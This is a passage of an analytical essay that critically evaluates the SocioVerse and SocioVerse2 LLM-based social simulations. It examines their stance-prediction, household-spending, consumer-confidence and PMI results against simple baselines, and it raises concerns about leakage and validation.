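Accuracy can be high while F1 is low, as in the first two rows. Accuracy is the share of posts for which the simulated user took the same stance (support, neutral or oppose) as the real one. F1 combines the share of a category's cases that the model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that category. The low scores imply that F1 here is an average over the three stances with equal weight. If 97 of 100 real posts are supportive, a program that always answers "support" is 97 per cent accurate.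 Its F1 is 0.98 for support and zero for the other two stances, which averages 0.33. The simulated users did little better. Mou and colleagues explain that the simulated users struggled to produce anything other than support, whereas real users also post things with no clear stance, such as links.

The attitude trends are better evidence. Adding GPT-3.5 improved the correlation in all 15 combinations of rule and movement, including some where the rule alone had moved in the wrong direction. But a correlation of 0.6 over 14 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9, and picking the best of five rules after the test makes the result look better than it is. Correlation also doesn't measure the level of support, which the combined simulations often overestimated.

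Leakage is a concern here too. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, after the MeToo and Black Lives Matter events but before the *Roe* ruling of June 2022. On *Roe*, the best combined simulation barely beat the best rule alone.

The observed attitudes also came partly from a model, since GPT-3.5 labelled the stance of the real tweets. But people wrote those tweets, so this test has a link to human behaviour that the ChatGPT test lacks. Zhang and colleagues' report on SocioVerse2 describes a new implementation of these simulations but repeats the scores from the 2024 study, so it adds no independent confirmation.

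### Do simulated people differ enough?

A simulation can match the average person and still misrepresent a society. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona", because training rewards the most likely text and so favours common views over rare ones. In one experiment, players guessed two thirds of the average guess. Like humans, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, but it chose other numbers much less often than they did.

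Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots shows why this matters. Suppose each of 100 people will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If everyone instead had the average threshold of about 50, nobody would start. A simulation with the right average but too little variety would therefore predict no riot.

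Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies. Fourteen compared their results with human data or findings from earlier research. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and most of those nine found less variation in the simulations than among humans. The review recommends that researchers report variation alongside averages and, where variation is too low, limit their claims to broad patterns in group behaviour. SocioVerse is not among the 21 studies, but Wu and colleagues list it among works whose predictive claims go beyond what the models can do.

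The ChatGPT test can't refute this criticism. KL divergence would normally reveal a lack of variety, as it did for Simulation B above, but if a model makes both the simulated respondents and the reference group too uniform, the two distributions still match.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make a broader objection. Their review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, found that researchers still pay too little attention to validation, which has been a weakness of agent-based models for decades. They argue that language models may make it worse, because nobody can inspect the reasons for a simulated person's behaviour and the results are hard to replicate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still calls validation methods for such simulations "nascent".

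Defenders of the method accept much of this. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) name diversity as a central requirement and give an example of models lacking it. In a game where players choose a number from 11 to 20, language models almost always picked 19 or 20, while the human median was 17. But Anthis and colleagues see this as a problem researchers can work on, and argue that simulations could provide data that would be too costly or difficult to collect from people.

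Research on simulated survey respondents has had mixed results. According to Wu and colleagues, Argyle and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3, given the profiles of real survey respondents, reproduced many of the links between people's backgrounds, attitudes and votes. A year later, Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with those in the ANES, the survey behind SocioVerse's election test. The averages were close, but ChatGPT's answers varied too little, and the relationships between attributes were sometimes the opposite of those in the human data. A simulation that gets these relationships wrong could still predict a state's vote share accurately but be wrong about why people voted as they did.

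## The test on household spending in China, and the economic forecasts that followed

In the third test, Zhang and colleagues simulated how much people in China spend each month on food, housing and other things. Unlike the ChatGPT test, this one had real figures for comparison. China's National Bureau of Statistics collects income and spending records from 160,000 households, and the researchers compared their simulation with its published averages.

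### Respondents and their incomes

The team drew 16,000 respondents from Rednote and spread them over 31 regions in proportion to population, leaving out Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The team trained Rednote classifiers for four attributes, but region is not one of them, so it is unclear how the team knew where users lived.

Each respondent also needed an income. The team had only regional averages, so it generated individual incomes from two standard curves. About 90 per cent of people got an income from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, so most people earn less than the average and a few earn far more. The top 10 per cent got theirs from a Pareto distribution, in which the share of people earning at least $x$ falls as a power of $x$:

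$$P(X \ge x) = C x^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, for example, a quarter of the people above the high-income threshold earn more than twice that threshold.

A log-normal curve is defined by its spread as well as its average. The team based the spread on earlier research and doesn't report its value, but the official median gives a rough figure for comparison. In a log-normal distribution with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the median is $m/\sqrt{1+s^2/m^2}$. China's median disposable income in 2023 was 84 per cent of the average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 times the average.

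Zhang and colleagues don't describe any step that matches these incomes to the users who receive them. A student who posts about cheap canteen meals could be assigned a company director's income, and the model would then have to simulate someone whose posts and income contradict each other.

### Results by model and category

Eight of the 17 questions are about monthly spending, one for each category in the official statistics, and each offers five ranges to choose from. The other nine, on topics such as financial pressure and health insurance, do not count towards the scores.

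| Model | KL, all regions | NRMSE, all regions | KL, top ten | NRMSE, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70b | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.039 |

Llama3 was clearly the best, and every model did better in the ten regions with the highest GDP, which Zhang and colleagues call "developed". If they mean total GDP, these are China's largest regional economies rather than its richest per person, and would include populous Henan and Sichuan but not Beijing.

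The NRMSE figures appear to be errors in each category's share of total spending. The paper doesn't say so, but treating them this way reproduces Llama's KL divergence almost exactly. An error of 0.11 for housing would then mean its share was typically off by 11 percentage points.

| Category | Official share of spending | Llama3 error | Errors of four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily necessities and services | 5.7% | 0.007 | 0.006–0.010 |
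| Clothing | 5.5% | 0.012 | 0.015–0.019 |
| Transport and communication | 13.6% | 0.016 | 0.017–0.027 |
| Education and entertainment | 10.8% | 0.018 | 0.017–0.024 |
| Healthcare | 9.2% | 0.023 | 0.041–0.062 |
| Food | 29.8% | 0.037 | 0.031–0.040 |
| Housing | 22.7% | 0.052 | 0.102–0.120 |
| Other | 2.6% | 0.008 | 0.005–0.010 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, excluding the "other" category, the models are best at daily necessities and worst at housing. But daily necessities make up only 6 per cent of spending, which leaves little room for a large error. Relative to the size of each category, the models did best on food, and most of them did even worse on healthcare than on housing. Llama's lead comes almost entirely from housing and healthcare.

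The wording of the question may explain part of the housing error. It lists "rent, mortgage, property fees, maintenance", while national statistics normally treat buying a home as investment and count an estimated rent for homeowners. The official figures are also averages per person, so a parent who pays the rent for a family of three would report three times the official amount.

### The middle option is usually right

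The answer options make the test much easier than it looks. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2023* gives yearly spending per person. Divided by twelve, the national average falls within the middle option in seven of the eight categories:

| Yuan per month | Middle option | National average | Urban average | Rural average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
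| Food | 651–800 | 665 | 791 | 490 |
| Clothing | 101–150 | 123 | 157 | 77 |
| Housing | 501–800 | 508 | 652 | 308 |
| Daily necessities and services | 121–160 | 127 | 159 | 83 |
| Transport and communication | 301–400 | 304 | 375 | 207 |
| Education and entertainment | 201–300 | 242 | 299 | 163 |
| Healthcare | 201–300 | 205 | 238 | 160 |
| Other | 61–90 | 58 | 79 | 28 |
| *KL divergence if everyone picks the middle option* | | *0.003* | *0.003* | *0.011* |

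The last row, which is not from the paper, shows how a program would score if it ignored every profile and always chose the middle option. It would score 0.003 on the national figures, against 0.016 for the best model. The calculation counts each middle option as the midpoint of its range (725 yuan for food and 650 for housing) and compares the resulting shares with the official ones.

The two scores are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues scored each region separately, and a constant answer would do worse in regions with unusual spending patterns. They also give no rule for turning an option into an amount, so the midpoints are an assumption. Still, a researcher needs to know how well the constant answer does in the 31 regions before crediting a model with any knowledge of Chinese households.

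The rural column shows that an answer can score well even when every amount is wrong. The constant answer, which is always the middle option, is above the rural average in every category. Its KL divergence is still only 0.011, because rural households spend less on everything and the shares change much less than the amounts.

This may also explain why the models did better in the top ten regions. The constant answer fits urban spending better than rural spending, so a model that tends to choose middle answers would score better in more urban regions even if it had no information about them.

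A different problem is that the answer options may be too low for very rich regions. Suppose people in an expensive city spend an average of 1,500 yuan a month on housing, out of 4,000 in total. The constant answer would put housing at 25 per cent of spending, when the true share is 37.5 per cent. The highest option is "Above 1200 CNY", and if the team counted it as 1,200, the simulated average could not reach 1,500 even if every respondent chose it.

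### SocioVerse2 adds time

In September 2026 the team published SocioVerse2, which follows a population over many steps. Zhang and colleagues build it on an idea from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, that behaviour depends on both the person and the surroundings:

$$B = f(P, E) \qquad\qquad E_{t+1} = g(E_t, B_t)$$

$P$ is the population, $E$ its environment and $B$ the resulting behaviour. The function $f$ can be a language model, a written rule, a trained policy or a mixture, and researchers can replace it without changing the rest of the system. In the second equation, what people do at step $t$ changes the environment they face at the next step.

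One of the team's examples is a version of Schelling's segregation model that uses 781 real census tracts in Chicago. At one step, a scheduled event adds two transit stations to a tract. Each household sees conditions in its area and any news addressed to it, then decides whether to move. In this case, 93 households want to move and 37 do. The program then updates the racial mix of the tracts, which households take into account at the next step.

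The simulation began with a map less segregated than the real city. Over 15 steps, the Black–White dissimilarity index rose from 0.716 to 0.782, compared with 0.835 in the 2010 census. This index is the share of either group that would have to move for every tract to have the same mix. When the team removed race from the prompt, segregation fell. A written rule came closer to the census on this index, at 0.839, but separated Asian and White residents too much.

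SocioVerse2 also lets researchers test interventions. To study a media campaign at step 5, the program replays the first four steps from its records and then continues twice, once with the campaign and once without. If $Y$ is the outcome of interest and $E'$ the environment with the campaign, the simulated effect is

$$\Delta_t = Y(E'_t) - Y(E_t)$$

Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the intervention alone. That claim is too strong for a single pair of runs, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Researchers would have to repeat both branches to separate the intervention's effect from chance.

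For studies of real events, a data service draws on 21 sources and returns only what was public at each simulated date, so that the prompt contains no later news.

### Forecasting consumer confidence

The team used this design to nowcast monthly economic indices, that is, to estimate them before their release. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated the consumer confidence surveys of the United States, the European Union and Japan.

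None of the ten million social media users take part. The 5,000 core households come from a US Census Bureau survey of income, with attitudes such as optimism estimated from a second survey. For the US index, GPT-4o reads each household's profile and the month's economic news, and gives the probabilities of a positive, neutral or negative answer to five questions. A statistical step extends the answers to 250,000 households. Finally, the program blends the result with last month's official value:

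$$\text{forecast}_t = \lambda \times \text{official}_{t-1} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{simulated}_t$$

Huang and colleagues compared the forecasts for the 75 months from January 2020 to March 2026 with those of 12 statistical methods. The errors below are the average number of index points by which the forecasts missed, and the three indices use different scales.

| | United States | European Union | Japan |
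|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3.45 | 1.607 | 1.363 |
| Best of the 12 other methods | 3.77 | 1.681 | 1.374 |
| Improvement | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Weight on last month's value ($\lambda$) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The simulation ranked first in every region, but in Japan its margin was negligible and last month's number made up 70 per cent of the forecast. The team didn't build local populations for the EU and Japan. The simulation's lead was more consistent around shocks such as the start of the pandemic, when methods that extrapolate from the past tend to lag. Across 19 such episodes in the US, it had the lowest combined error of 14 methods, though the team chose the episodes with hindsight.

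The 12 methods do not include the simplest forecast, which repeats last month's value. Huang and colleagues report its results only for the six months they used to choose the weight $\lambda$. In the US, its RMSE for those months was 4.52, compared with 4.18 for the unblended simulation and 3.18 for the blend. Blending helps because the two forecasts make different errors, but the 3.18 figure overstates the blend's accuracy, since the team chose the weight that worked best in those months.

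In the monthly values that the report on SocioVerse2 lists for September 2025 to June 2026, the simulation missed the US value by an average of 2.07 points, slightly more than the 2.02 points from repeating the previous value. In the EU and Japan, the simulation's average error was about half that of repeating the previous value (0.41 against 0.80 points in the EU, and 0.62 against 1.14 in Japan).

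However, the US values in that list seem to be dated a month late. The list gives 58.2 for September 2025, 55.1 for October and 53.6 for November. The University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers (2025), which produce the index, reported 58.2 for August and 55.1 for September, and the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *High prices remain key concern; sentiment holds steady* (2025) gives 53.6 for October. The mistake may be only in the list, but if it also affects the data used for scoring, the simulation was predicting numbers that were already public.

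### Results past the training date

To rule out knowledge leakage, Huang and colleagues tested the US simulation on data from April to June 2026, which they say is after GPT-4o's training cutoff. The average error was 2.74 points, compared with 3.53 for the best of the 12 methods. They acknowledge that three months are too few to establish much.

The stated training cutoff of March 2026 is also hard to believe, because GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and OpenAI gives its cutoff as October 2023. If OpenAI's date applies here, 29 of the 75 months in the main test fall after the model's training data ends, and reporting those months separately would give a far better test.

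The team also tested the system with parts removed, over a different period in which the full version had an average error of 1.36. The error rose to 2.03 without the statistical extension to more households, 2.53 without last month's value, 3.35 without the economic news and 3.48 without the household profiles. News and profiles therefore seem to matter more here than users' posts did in the election test.

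The paper does not explain why extending the 5,000 core households to 25,000 gave an error of 6.10, while extending them to 250,000 gave 1.72. The additional households contain no new answers from the model, and random variation among 25,000 respondents can shift the US index by only about half a point, so something else must have changed.

Huang and colleagues also report that their index improves forecasts of home sales and construction, but the evidence is thin. They fitted a model with about ten variables to 12 months of data and tested it on the next three months. In their formulas, the comparison model includes the official index twice, and the model being tested replaces one copy with the simulated index. This amounts to adding a variable, which can never worsen a model's fit to the data it was fitted on.

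### Forecasting the purchasing managers' index

The second nowcast simulates 300 US manufacturing firms. The purchasing managers' index (PMI) comes from a monthly survey that asks managers whether orders, production, employment, deliveries and inventories have gone up or down, and a value above 50 means that manufacturing is expanding. In the simulation, equations update each firm's condition and a language model answers the survey as its manager. These are the results for the 32 months after the model's training cutoff, from November 2023 to June 2026:

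| Method | Average error | Correct direction | Correct side of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.892 | 58.6% | 87.5% |
| Last month's value | 0.894 | – | 84.4% |
| Market consensus | 0.922 | 51.7% | 90.6% |
| Simulation combined with consensus | 0.898 | 51.7% | 90.6% |
| "Mechanical-threshold twin" | 0.940 | 65.5% | 87.5% |

Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the simulation has predictive value. The simulation beats repeating last month's value by 0.002 points, for an index published to one decimal place. The direction scores imply that the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 17 of 29 months and the consensus in 15.

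They also write that the simulation was the best at predicting direction after the cutoff, but their appendix contradicts this. The "twin", which judging by its name uses fixed thresholds in place of the model's answers, got 19 of 29 directions right, more than the simulation. It also predicted direction better than the simulation in the earlier test period, from January 2022 to October 2023.

An experiment on data from 2019 to 2021 raises the same doubt about the language model's contribution. When the team replaced the model's answers with a fixed rule, the average error in the forecasts of monthly change fell slightly, from 1.948 to 1.900, and the share that got the direction right rose from 44 to 51 per cent. The fixed rule somewhat increased the error in forecasts of the index's level, but giving all firms the same profile reduced it. Carrying information over from the previous month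 helped the level forecasts most.

Leakage is unlikely to have inflated these scores. The model's training data could have covered the earlier test period, but the simulation's average error in that period was larger than that of the market consensus. The error should have been smaller if the model was reproducing published values from its training data.

### What SocioVerse2 repairs and what remains

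The new design fixes several faults of the 2025 tests. Respondents can react to one another and to changing events, and the team compares its economic forecasts with those of simple methods and tests them on months after the stated training cutoffs. Not every study uses all of these changes. The simulated consumers still answer independently, as in 2025. In a third economic study, on car brands in Germany, the team used the real market shares to adjust the simulated ones before comparing the two, so it calls the result a reconstruction.

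Zhang and colleagues list bias in the language models as a limitation. The models may overrepresent English-language and Western views, and a detailed profile does not guarantee that a model decides as the real person would. Another limitation is cost, since the Chicago simulation of 19,235 agents over 15 steps took about 275,000 calls to a language model, even though similar households shared decisions. The team ran each economic simulation only once per region or index, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

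They also warn that a difference between two simulated branches is not evidence of a real effect unless it is validated outside the simulation. A forecast of consumer confidence can be checked against the official figure within weeks, but a policy that nobody adopted has no real outcome to compare with. Researchers could instead simulate policies that some cities adopted and others did not, and check whether the simulated difference matches the real one.
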